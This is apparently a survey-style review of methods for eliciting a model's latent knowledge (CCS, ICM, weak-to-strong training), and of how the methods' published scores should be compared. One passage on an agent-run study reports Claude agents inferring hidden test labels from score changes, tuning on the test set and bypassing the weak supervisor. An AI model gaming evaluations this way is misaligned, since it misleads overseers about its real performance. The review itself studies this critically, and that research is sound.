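A change of ceiling can change a PGR as much as a better method would. For example, a hypothetical supervisor at 62% and student at 70% would have a PGR of 80% with the OpenAI team's probe ceiling of 72%, but 40% with its fine-tuning ceiling of 82%. The probe's ceiling also depends on earlier training, and it rose to 78% when the team fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the probe with gold labels. The choice of ceiling may matter less for very capable models. In a comparison on seven tasks, putting five gold-labelled examples in the prompt became competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks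 for the largest models.

For its ChatGPT preference data, the OpenAI team added a training step in which models learn to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which reply people preferred. This improved both the students and the models trained on gold labels, so the team rightly gave the ceiling model the same extra step. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Using the old ceiling would have overstated the improvement.

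For CCS, the bottom of the gap is harder to choose than the top. CCS averaged 71.2% and logistic regression 83.7%, excluding T0, which had trained on most of the datasets. Zero-shot prompting scored 62.8%, or 67.2% after Burns and colleagues calibrated it by moving the cut-off so that half of the answers fell on each side. If the zero-shot score replaces the supervisor's score in the formula, CCS recovers 40% of the gap without calibration and 24% with it.

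When comparing scores from the ICM experiments, the main issue is the number of labels. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,048 to 2,560 examples per dataset. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, and when Shrivastava and colleagues used them all, accuracy after fine-tuning on gold labels rose by about ten points. The simple unsupervised methods they tested gained less or nothing from the extra questions. They did not run ICM at that size, so the finding that ICM matches gold labels applies to a few thousand labels, and nobody knows yet whether it holds for the full datasets.

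On Alpaca, a method can beat the upper baseline, which is training on human labels, because those labels can contain errors. ICM did beat it. Each training label comes from one annotator, whereas each test label is a majority vote of four. A PGR above 100% is therefore possible on this dataset.

### Gold labels that choose a probe's sign and layer

CCS does not determine which group of statements is the true one. Burns and colleagues (2022) therefore use the higher of the two possible test accuracies, so a probe that is right 30% of the time is scored as 70%. On 400 balanced questions, this would also raise the average score for random guessing from 50% to about 52%.

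The benefit of using labels to choose a probe's sign can be much larger when the probe has random weights, because its direction may happen to line up with truth or with falsehood. Mallen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some random probes reach a high AUROC only because labels determined their sign. They added random probes as a baseline and found that reasonably informative ones were fairly common. A good CCS score is therefore more convincing when reported alongside the scores of random probes whose signs were also chosen with labels.

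Choosing a probe's sign takes very few labels. If a probe is right on 70% of questions under the correct sign, a majority vote over eleven labelled questions picks that sign about 92% of the time. Mallen and colleagues choose the sign on a separate labelled validation set, so at least the test labels don't affect the choice. On a task that nobody can grade, even eleven reliable labels may be hard to find, although they could come from easier questions if the probe works on those as well as the hard ones.

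Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the true one without using labels. If the probe puts two statements into different groups, such as "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237", one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" therefore makes a false statement, and joining them with "or" makes a true one, so the group containing the "and" statement must be the false group. This works only if the model also represents the truth of combined statements, and the reported accuracies don't depend on this method.

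Researchers also choose which layer's activations to use. The 2022 experiments use the last layer by default. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer, and Burns and colleagues chose between them by the lower CCS loss, which needs no labels. This choice affects one of their best-known results, that CCS kept its accuracy on UnifiedQA when wrongly answered questions came before the one being tested. That result used the encoder's activations. With the decoder's, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as for zero-shot prompting.

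When Wen and colleagues compared CCS with ICM, they reported CCS's best accuracy on each dataset over all layers and both signs. This favours CCS, so it cannot explain why ICM did better, but it makes the CCS figures hard to use in other comparisons. On Alpaca, CCS reached 53% on 933 test items, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the probes at several dozen layers had made random predictions, the best of them would typically have reached 53% or 54%, or slightly less if neighbouring layers made similar predictions. The Alpaca result is therefore probably no better than chance.

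Whether it is legitimate to choose a layer using labels depends on the setting. Mallen and colleagues pick the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's does. If the best AUROC is 0.90, they take the first layer with at least 0.88. They calculate this on labelled data similar to the training data. In their test of transfer from easy to hard questions, they use easy questions, which the setup already assumes have trustworthy labels. If a method is presented as needing no labels, choosing its layer this way would be a hidden form of supervision.

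CCS fits its probe without labels, but its published accuracy reflects a choice that used them, and in Wen and colleagues' comparison it reflects dozens of such choices. Choosing a prompt can also require labels. To test how few examples CCS needs, Burns and colleagues trained it with the single prompt that had the highest zero-shot accuracy, and identifying that prompt requires gold labels.

### Prompts and missing names

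Changing a prompt's wording often changes scores by more than the difference between two methods. In the 2022 experiments, CCS led calibrated zero-shot prompting by an average of 4.0 points, but accuracy varied across prompts with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting. A study that used only one prompt per dataset could easily have found the opposite order on some datasets.

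The stray space at the end of the ICM prompts probably had a similar but smaller effect, since removing it raised zero-shot accuracy slightly. Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space for their own methods but could not reproduce ICM, so they copied its scores from the original paper. They note that their charts therefore compare methods that used different prompts. ICM may look a little worse than it should as a result.

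Shrivastava and colleagues' results differed more when they reran the task about bloggers' gender. Zero-shot accuracy was about 75%, while Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. Prompting with many gold-labelled examples gave about 78% instead of 80%. Shrivastava and colleagues don't know why the results differed, but they suspect that the prompt format is part of the reason. The gap between the zero-shot baseline and the gold-label ceiling shrank from about 15 points to 3. A method with 74% accuracy would have closed 60% of the original gap, but in the rerun it would have scored below the baseline.

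The figures from Lang and colleagues cannot be checked against an OpenAI result on BoolQ, because OpenAI scrambled its dataset names. The supervisors are also described in misleadingly similar terms. Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 itself, while OpenAI's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. A small model from the student's own family may well make different mistakes from an older, unrelated one.

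### What has to match

Before setting two scores side by side, a reader should check that the studies agree on:

- the test items, their format and the proportion of each answer
- the measure, and how the researchers averaged it over datasets
- the model, and for PGR also the supervisor and its raw score
- the ceiling, including how many gold labels went into it
- the prompt, for the baselines as well as for the new method
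- any choice that used gold labels, such as a probe's sign or layer, the prompt, or when to stop training

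## Results of methods tested on the same data

Many of these mismatches disappear when one team runs several methods on the same items. Most such experiments compare methods within one line of work, and few compare weak-to-strong training with unsupervised elicitation.

### CCS, prompting and a supervised probe

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS, calibrated zero-shot prompting, and a probe trained on gold labels on the same ten datasets. The averages in the table exclude T0, which had already been trained on most of these datasets.

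| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 65.3% | 90.5% |

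Without T5, CCS's lead over zero-shot prompting would shrink from 4.0 points to 1.9. T5 and GPT-J answered zero-shot prompts only a little better than chance, so a method that doesn't use their outputs had a lot of room to improve on them. UnifiedQA had already been trained to answer questions, and there CCS added only 1.7 points. RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily answer zero-shot prompts, so the researchers first fine-tuned both on MNLI, a dataset about whether one text implies another, and used the fine-tuned versions for both zero-shot prompting and CCS.

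The T0 results are not a fair comparison with prompting, but they show a weakness of CCS. The supervised probe reached 90.5%, so a linear rule could recover the answers from the activations, but CCS still missed many of them. Fitting a single CCS probe to all ten datasets together raised T0's score to 84.8%, but raised the average of the other five models by only 0.3 points.

The rule for choosing a direction seems to matter less than the contrast pairs and the normalization. Taking the top principal component and searching for two tight clusters (70.2%) each scored only about one point below CCS. The choice of training data also mattered little, at least in one case. CCS probes trained on Amazon polarity averaged 71.8% on the other datasets.

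Averages over ten datasets can hide unreliable results. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reran CCS on nine datasets, with 30 random starting points per dataset. The probes scored 93% on Amazon reviews and 87% on IMDB, but on some datasets they did not reliably reach a good solution. Even on IMDB, accuracy varied by about 7 points between starting points at one of the two token positions tested. The 2022 procedure keeps the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which should remove some bad starts, but only where low loss goes with high accuracy.

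### Plain weak labels and attempts to improve on them

In the first weak-to-strong study, by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, the auxiliary confidence loss produced the largest improvement. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. (The paper's introduction gives a PGR of about half for plain fine-tuning of GPT-4, which would make the improvement smaller.) For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

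On seven of these tasks, the OpenAI team also put five weakly labelled examples into the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The largest students did about as well this way as with plain fine-tuning, and sometimes better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still did better than prompting. On such tasks, a weak supervisor may therefore mostly provide a description of the task, which a few examples can also give.

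EleutherAI repeated OpenAI's basic weak-to-strong experiment in 2024 with much smaller models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. This is good evidence that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or unpublished details of its setup.

The evidence for the confidence loss was much weaker. This loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI's two tests, which also take the size of each difference into account, gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test that only counts wins would give about 0.013, so the five defeats must have been fairly large compared with the typical win. EleutherAI also tried two other modified losses. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy, and the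 best of three attempts will look good partly by luck.

The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's charts and found that the confidence loss had little effect at that point in OpenAI's results too.

EleutherAI then trained two kinds of probe on activations from a middle layer of the student, with the weak labels as targets. One was logistic regression, and the other labelled an item according to the 50 training items with the most similar activations. The team used the probes to answer test questions directly, to drop the 10% of training items on which a probe disagreed most with the weak label, and to relabel the training set. All three methods did worse than plain weak-to-strong training on many datasets, with occasional exceptions. The experiment did not test CCS, because the probes learned from weak labels.

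EleutherAI also relabelled the training data with the student's predictions, trained a fresh copy of the student on it, and repeated this once more, but results did not consistently improve. The team suggested that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model "knows" about these tasks. This may be true, but the attempts could also have failed because these particular methods were poor.

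### ICM, CCS and gold labels

The latest version of the ICM paper gives the most direct comparison between the 2022 and 2025 methods. Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K-verification and the 70B model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. They fine-tuned these models separately on ICM's labels, GPT-4o's labels, and gold or human labels. To get GPT-4o's labels, they queried it ten times about each item and took the majority answer.

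| Dataset | Zero-shot | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | About 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K-verification | About 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | About 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) |

ICM came within about one point of gold labels on the first two datasets, close enough to call a match at this sample size. Its 2.5-point lead over human labels on Alpaca is less secure because, with only 933 test items, sampling alone could account for much of it.

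ICM's lead over CCS is far too large to be chance, even though CCS had the advantage of using its best layer on each dataset. But the two methods differ in several ways. ICM's labels were used to fine-tune the model, while the CCS probe left it unchanged. The comparison doesn't include a probe trained on gold labels, so we can't tell how much of the 28-point difference on TruthfulQA would remain if both methods extracted answers in the same way. On that dataset, ICM also received groups of answers derived from the gold labels. GSM8K doesn't have this problem, and there CCS scored 19 points above zero-shot prompting, compared with 29 for ICM.

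An experiment with probes provides part of the missing comparison. A researcher who was mentoring follow-up work described it in a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement of ICM. The probe builds on the same idea as ICM and looks for a consistent set of labels that a linear classifier can predict well when some items are held out. With 100 unlabelled training items and activations from Llama 2 13B, it recovered about 100% of the gap to a supervised probe on several datasets that researchers often use to study truth in activations. It failed on AG-News, possibly because of an odd prompt format.

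Shrivastava and colleagues ran CCS on a few datasets of this kind, and it did about as well as the new probe, which was often very close to the supervised ceiling. In hindsight they weren't very surprised, because both methods look for a direction that separates the two groups of statements by a wide margin. After this comparison, the new probe's results no longer looked like support for mutual predictability, since the two ideas perform alike when the means of extraction is the same, at least on easy data. Much of ICM's lead over CCS in the table may come from prompting and fine-tuning rather than from a better criterion for choosing labels.

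### Equally accurate labels with random errors

ICM's labels contain errors, yet training on them works about as well as training on gold labels. To test whether this is because the models tolerate label noise, so that any labels of similar accuracy would do, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. They then put each set into long prompts for the Llama models. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely.

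*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) repeated the control on four new datasets. (Feng also co-wrote the ICM paper.) The task was to predict the views of a particular group, such as one country's people or one party's supporters, so the "gold" label here is what most of the group thinks. ICM labelled the examples, which then went into a chat model's prompt.

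| Dataset | What the model predicts or writes | ICM's labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | A country's most common answer to a survey question | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | The most common answer among Democrats, Republicans or Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Which of two replies a type of user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | A free answer that represents a political group, with a score from 0 to 5 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

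These results are for Llama 3.1 70B. Labels with the same accuracy but random errors did worse on all four datasets, by roughly eight points on the two surveys and by less on the others. On GlobalOpinionQA, they were no more useful than no examples.

Results were more mixed with smaller models. Mahbub and colleagues tested six models on the four datasets, and ICM beat gold labels in 8 of the 24 combinations. But on GlobalOpinionQA, only the largest model did as well with ICM as with gold labels, and the rest got about half to two-thirds of the improvement that gold labels gave. The smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with none on three datasets. The averages also hid differences between groups. Even with the 70B model, predictions for Nigeria and Russia did not improve significantly, and those for Brazil got worse.

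The control shows that ICM's errors do less harm than random ones, but this might not be specific to ICM. A model labelling its own data will mostly go wrong on questions it finds hard, whereas random flips also put wrong answers on easy questions, where they contradict what the model has good reason to believe. Random flips can also make related labels contradict each other. A much simpler method than ICM would probably also make less harmful errors, but neither control included labels from one.

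### How far simple methods get

Shrivastava and colleagues tested such methods on the ICM datasets. Their crudest baseline put two examples with random labels into the prompt. On the three main datasets, this recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many gold labels. Fine-tuning the model repeatedly on labels from this baseline recovered 62% to 96% of the gap between an untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels.

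Bootstrapping with consistent labels did even better, at 83% to 100% with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. These results leave hardly any room for a more elaborate method to do better.

The datasets differ in how much the labels matter:

- On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one point of prompting with a few gold labels.
- On GSM8K, random labels took accuracy up to about 61% with four examples, whereas gold labels reached about 68% with sixteen. It took at least two rounds of bootstrapping to close much of this difference.
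- On TruthfulQA, four randomly labelled examples added about 13 points to zero-shot accuracy, and each round of bootstrapping brought it closer to the result with gold labels.
- On the bloggers' gender task, random labels were significantly worse than no examples. One round of bootstrapping was enough to match gold labels.

With a short prompt, Alpaca is therefore a very weak test of whether a method finds good labels. The result is also hard to reconcile with the perturbed-label control if ICM's labels kept their advantage on Alpaca. Prompt length may explain the discrepancy, since one wrong label mainly shows the model the format, while 160 labels with random errors could teach it that the answers follow no pattern.

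An even simpler method often worked with fine-tuning. The researchers asked the model each question zero-shot, fixed contradictions in its answers and trained it on them. This nearly matched training on gold labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. Using only the model's most confident answers as examples helped on TruthfulQA in the first round of bootstrapping but made little difference after that.

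The two teams disagree about why ICM works. Shrivastava and colleagues credit bootstrapping and consistency, while Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part, because removing the consistency rule often leaves the best achievable result unchanged and mainly makes runs less reliable. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, removing the rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always produced useless answers, such as the same label for every item.

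Opinion among people who have worked with the method has moved towards the simpler explanation. The mentor who built the ICM-inspired probe later added to the comment under the Wen and colleagues announcement, saying that the follow-up experiments had made mutual predictability seem less essential. Another commenter, who was replicating the project, thought consistency mattered much more, along with words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts. Mutual predictability may still play a role. Bootstrapping may increase it indirectly, and Shrivastava and colleagues had no working copy of ICM, so they could not test the method with that component removed.

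### More labels

The simple methods nearly matched training on gold labels only when there were about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, training on gold labels did roughly ten points better, and some of the simple methods got much worse. When Shrivastava and colleagues let a model keep relabelling the larger dataset as it trained, accuracy in some cases fell to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Keeping the labels fixed prevented the collapse, but the extra questions still brought no benefit.

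They think that the larger runs teach the model something new, which no elicitation method could be expected to do. If so, the ceiling from those runs is a poor measure of what the model already knew. But it is the relevant ceiling for anyone who could collect 30,000 good labels and wants to know how much accuracy they would lose without them. In round numbers, a method that raises accuracy from 48% to 77% recovers 97% of the gap when training on gold labels reaches 78%, but only 73% when it reaches 88%.

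Wen and colleagues found a similar limit with reward models for Claude, tested on the public benchmark RewardBench. Training on 5,000 pairs with ICM's labels beat training on 512 pairs with high-quality human labels, by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the human labels also covered 5,000 pairs, ICM kept a slight lead with Haiku but fell behind with Sonnet. The difference was clearest on two difficult parts of the benchmark, where most of the reward models scored close to chance but Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

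This also changed the paper's main practical claim. Wen and colleagues first announced an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku that beat its human-supervised counterpart. The latest version of the paper instead describes one based on Claude 4 Sonnet that only matches its counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect that the human labels were better. Good human labels apparently still gave the stronger model something it could not supply itself on harder questions.

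### Trouble reproducing ICM

When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, label accuracy collapsed before the search had worked through 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%, well below the 80% that Wen and colleagues reported on test items. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers described similar problems.

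ICM has worked for other researchers on different data. Alizadeh and colleagues, none of whom worked on the ICM paper, used it to label moral judgments with four language models, and it beat both base models and chatbots that did not use ICM's labels. Mahbub and colleagues also had good results, but they ran the search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest score. Selecting labels by score requires no gold labels, and it may have helped them avoid the kind of run that failed on Alpaca. It would work only if failed runs score lower than successful ones, and Shrivastava and colleagues' accuracy curves cannot show whether they do.

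The failures don't show that ICM's original scores are wrong, but they do mean that anyone using the method on a task without answers can't rely on a single run. Bootstrapping is the safer choice for now. Canavan and colleagues tested it on the same problems as CCS, principal components and easy-to-hard probes. They read activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K, which gave CCS a small advantage over the other probes. None of the methods did reliably well once the researchers made the data less convenient. The study didn't include weak-to-strong training or fine-tuning.

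### Weak-to-strong training and unsupervised elicitation together

The 2026 experiment with Claude agents was the first to test both approaches on the same items. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built three testbeds with two possible answers per item. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Testbed | Training data and similar test items | Test items of a different kind or difficulty |
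|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions |
| Checking code | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The three founding papers used none of these data sources, so the results can't be compared with the older scores on BoolQ or TruthfulQA.

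The human researchers' baselines included four known methods. The first trained the student on all the weak labels, the second on only the confident ones, and the third on labels from a form of unsupervised elicitation that starts with the student's zero-shot answers. In the fourth, the student learned to write critiques that help the supervisor. The researchers also tried a highly optimized zero-shot prompt. Most of these baselines had a PGR of around 0.2, and the best on chat preferences reached 0.23.

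That gives neither approach a clear advantage. Unsupervised elicitation may look weaker here than in ICM's results on Alpaca because the scoring scale is different. An unsupervised method scores above zero here only if it beats a supervisor trained on gold labels. The student is also far smaller than the 70B model in the Alpaca experiment, and the baseline was not the full ICM search.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the chat testbed for a total of 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Besides the method that reached a PGR of 0.97, the researchers describe five others:

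| Method | PGR on chat preferences | How it treats the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | Gives more weight to labels that a CCS probe agrees with |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimates how reliable each label is and combines it with the strong model's own answer |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's activations |
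| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Starts with the labels the supervisor is most confident about and adds the rest later |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Softens the labels of examples from which the student learns little |

The method at the top of the table combines the main ideas from CCS and weak-to-strong training. It uses contrast pairs whose two halves contain the same replies in opposite order. For each of 16 random seeds, it fits a CCS probe to every layer of the strong model and keeps the layer with the lowest loss. It then chooses the sign that makes the probe agree with most of the weak labels. Choosing the layer and sign this way requires no gold labels, whereas many published CCS scores rely on gold labels for one or both choices.

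The student next trains on a sample in which labels that the probe supports appear more often. Then, using unlabelled training examples, the method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves them in whichever direction makes its predictions more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places. Finally, it combines the predictions from all 16 seeds.

This is probably the best evidence so far that the two lines of work can help each other. The weak labels specify the task, and the unsupervised part determines which labels to trust. It isn't clear how much of the 0.93 is due to CCS, since the final search and the combination of 16 models may account for a good part of it. The success of overlap density is also surprising, because EleutherAI found that a similar filter, based on how well the weak labels fit the student's activations, did worse than plain training.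 The agents' version may have done better because it removed half of the data instead of a tenth and used several signals, but the different datasets and models could matter just as much.

The scores are somewhat inflated because agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and used the test set to guide development. For example, they tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. They also changed their answers to the five test items they were least certain about, one at a time, and worked out the hidden labels from the change in score. On mathematics and code, agents found shortcuts that bypassed the weak supervisor, so the researchers used only the chat testbed for development.

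For a fairer test, the researchers applied two ideas from the chat testbed to mathematics and code data that the agents had not optimized for. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best idea worked on both. The second worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's zero-shot answers, which the method relied on heavily, were much weaker.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tested one method, the EM posterior, at production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset about helpful replies. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat testbed, depends on the strong model having a clear preference between two replies before any training. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, because they asked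 the model only for a one-token answer, "A" or "B", without letting it reason first. They describe no production test of the CCS hybrid or of the method that reached 0.97.

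## Whether the methods find truth or the most prominent feature

CCS and ICM reward answers for being confident, consistent or easy to predict, but neither method's formula includes a measure of truth. Given a set of film reviews, a label-free method could split them by sentiment, but it could equally split them by genre or length. Critics argue that such a method returns the most salient two-way distinction, meaning the one the model represents most strongly without any teaching.

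The most prominent feature of IMDB reviews is probably their sentiment, since people write reviews to give an opinion and the dataset contains no neutral ones. If so, a method that only finds the most prominent feature would score as well as one that finds the truth, because sentiment is also what the labels record. To tell the two methods apart, researchers need data in which some other feature is more prominent than the right answer.

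### Transfer between tasks

The best evidence that CCS finds something general is that its probes transfer between datasets. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others, partly to check that it had not just learned which label was more often right in one dataset. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other tasks, compared with 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Training on IMDB gave similar results to training on DBpedia-14, a topic classification dataset. Burns and colleagues suspect that easy tasks make good training data because the activations for right and wrong answers differ most clearly on those tasks.

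A probe that had only learned the tone of product reviews could not answer questions about a Wikipedia passage, so several tasks must share whatever feature the probes use. That feature could be truth, how well an answer fits the preceding text, or what an ordinary reader would say. The last two nearly always match the gold labels on the ten datasets, so transfer between datasets can't show which one the probes use. Some evidence counts against the simplest alternative, that CCS just recovers the model's output. In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better on the middle layers than on the last layer, which is closest to the output.

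The scoring may also make the transfer results look better than they are. Gold labels determine a probe's sign separately for each test set, so a probe that pointed towards truth on one dataset and towards falsehood on another would score well on both.

Burns and colleagues call truth a salient feature. They found that CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, which suggests that the truth direction is easy to find. The dispute is about whether truth is reliably the *most* salient distinction.

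### What the CCS loss allows

The original argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would be both consistent under negation and confident. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2023) proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth, because any rule that sorts the questions into two groups can satisfy it perfectly.

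Let h(q) be such a rule. For example, h could be 1 if a review has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number. Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

For a review with an even number of words, the scores are 1 and 0. The consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is [min(1, 0)]² = 0. For a review with an odd number of words, the scores are 0 and 1, and both losses are again zero. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and it classifies every review with an even number of words as positive.

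A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect probes. It shows that for any probe and any chosen set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. The new probe replaces each score s with 1 − s wherever the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because the original formula gives a lower loss for scores near 0 but not for scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a corrected loss that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike. The conclusion also holds for the original loss, because swapping the two scores, to 0.2 and 0.9, reverses the answer and leaves that loss unchanged.

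Both theorems are about probes that can assign scores freely, whereas a CCS probe is a linear function of the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such a probe could express an arbitrary rule, or that training would find it. The rule about even numbers would be difficult because both halves of a contrast pair contain the same review, so a feature for its length pushes both scores in the same direction, which the consistency loss penalizes. To give the halves opposite scores, the probe needs a feature that combines length and answer, such as "even and 'positive', or odd and 'negative'", and a model may well have no such feature.

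The proof therefore removes a reason to trust CCS but doesn't show that CCS fails. Whether it fails depends on which features the model represents and which of them training finds, and only experiments can settle that.

### Adding distractors to the standard datasets

Farquhar and colleagues took IMDB, BoolQ and DBpedia-14 from the CCS paper and changed the prompts. They tested CCS, the top principal component and k-means, which sorts points into two clusters. The models were the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, T5-11B, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the CCS runs, not only the one with the lowest loss.

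In the crudest test, a random half of the IMDB prompts ended with the added word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". All three methods had classified sentiment well on Chinchilla with the normal prompts, but with the added words their accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. The principal component and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. Many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy, while others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not. In a plot of Chinchilla's activations, positive and negative reviews were still separated, but less strongly than reviews with "Banana" and reviews with "Shed".

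Both halves of a pair end in the same random word, so the probes must have used a combination of that word and the answer. The activations therefore contain such combinations, at least for a distractor this strong. The random word was an unusually strong distractor because the researchers read the activations at the last token, which was now part of that word. The effect also varied between datasets. On DBpedia-14, the right choice remained more prominent than the random word in Chinchilla's activations, and the principal component still identified it.

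The second test is more realistic. The prompt introduces Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, it gives her opinion, which is "positive" or "negative" at random, and ends with "I think it is" and the proposed answer. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5. The instruction-trained model was more robust, so the researchers repeated the opinion several times to get a similar effect.

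A third test uses DBpedia-14 and leaves Alice's opinion implicit. She answers the example questions correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism, and the final question doesn't give her answer. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give, while the other two methods usually chose the right topic. The instruction-trained T5 also kept high accuracy.

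The experiments with Alice are harder to interpret than the one with bananas. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could match her explicit opinion just by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. The prompts also make the true answer unclear. If everyone copies Alice, "I think it is positive" may accurately report the speaker's view even when the review is negative. Similarly, if Alice would make the wrong choice in the third test, a sentence reporting that choice is true. But a user who wants to know about the review would still get the wrong answer.

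The fourth test varies the instructions in TruthfulQA prompts rather than adding a distractor. The default prompt gives a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true. One variant begins with instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and another attributes these instructions to a Professor Smith. Both variants improved accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for the principal component and k-means, but the differences were less systematic on the other models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge. This is their weakest evidence, because TruthfulQA's labels record literal truth, which is the standard the instructions tell the model to apply.

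A probe trained on gold labels worked well across the experiments, so the right answer could still be read from the activations. The methods therefore failed in the first two tests mostly because they found a different feature.

### How much the contrast pairs explain

If CCS's loss can't identify truth, its good performance on ordinary data needs an explanation. Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that most of this performance comes from the contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues cite his observation that the top principal component is 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the 2022 experiments, although it has no explicit consistency loss. This ratio slightly overstates the component's relative effectiveness, because random guessing already gets 50%. Above that baseline, the principal component gains 20.1 points and CCS gains 21.2, so the component is 95% as effective. Some of the remaining gap could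 come from the cut-off, which only CCS can adjust.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal component gave the same answer more often than two independent methods would. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions. Higher agreement is only modest evidence for Emmons's view, because any two methods that use the same activations will tend to fail on the same hard questions.

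Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give a mathematical reason for the similarity. Let X and Y be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Normalization makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term raises the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The top principal component maximizes this variance, so it rewards much the same properties as the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues exaggerate when they describe it as ignoring consistency entirely. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* rewrites CCS as an eigenproblem, the type of calculation PCA uses, with similar performance.

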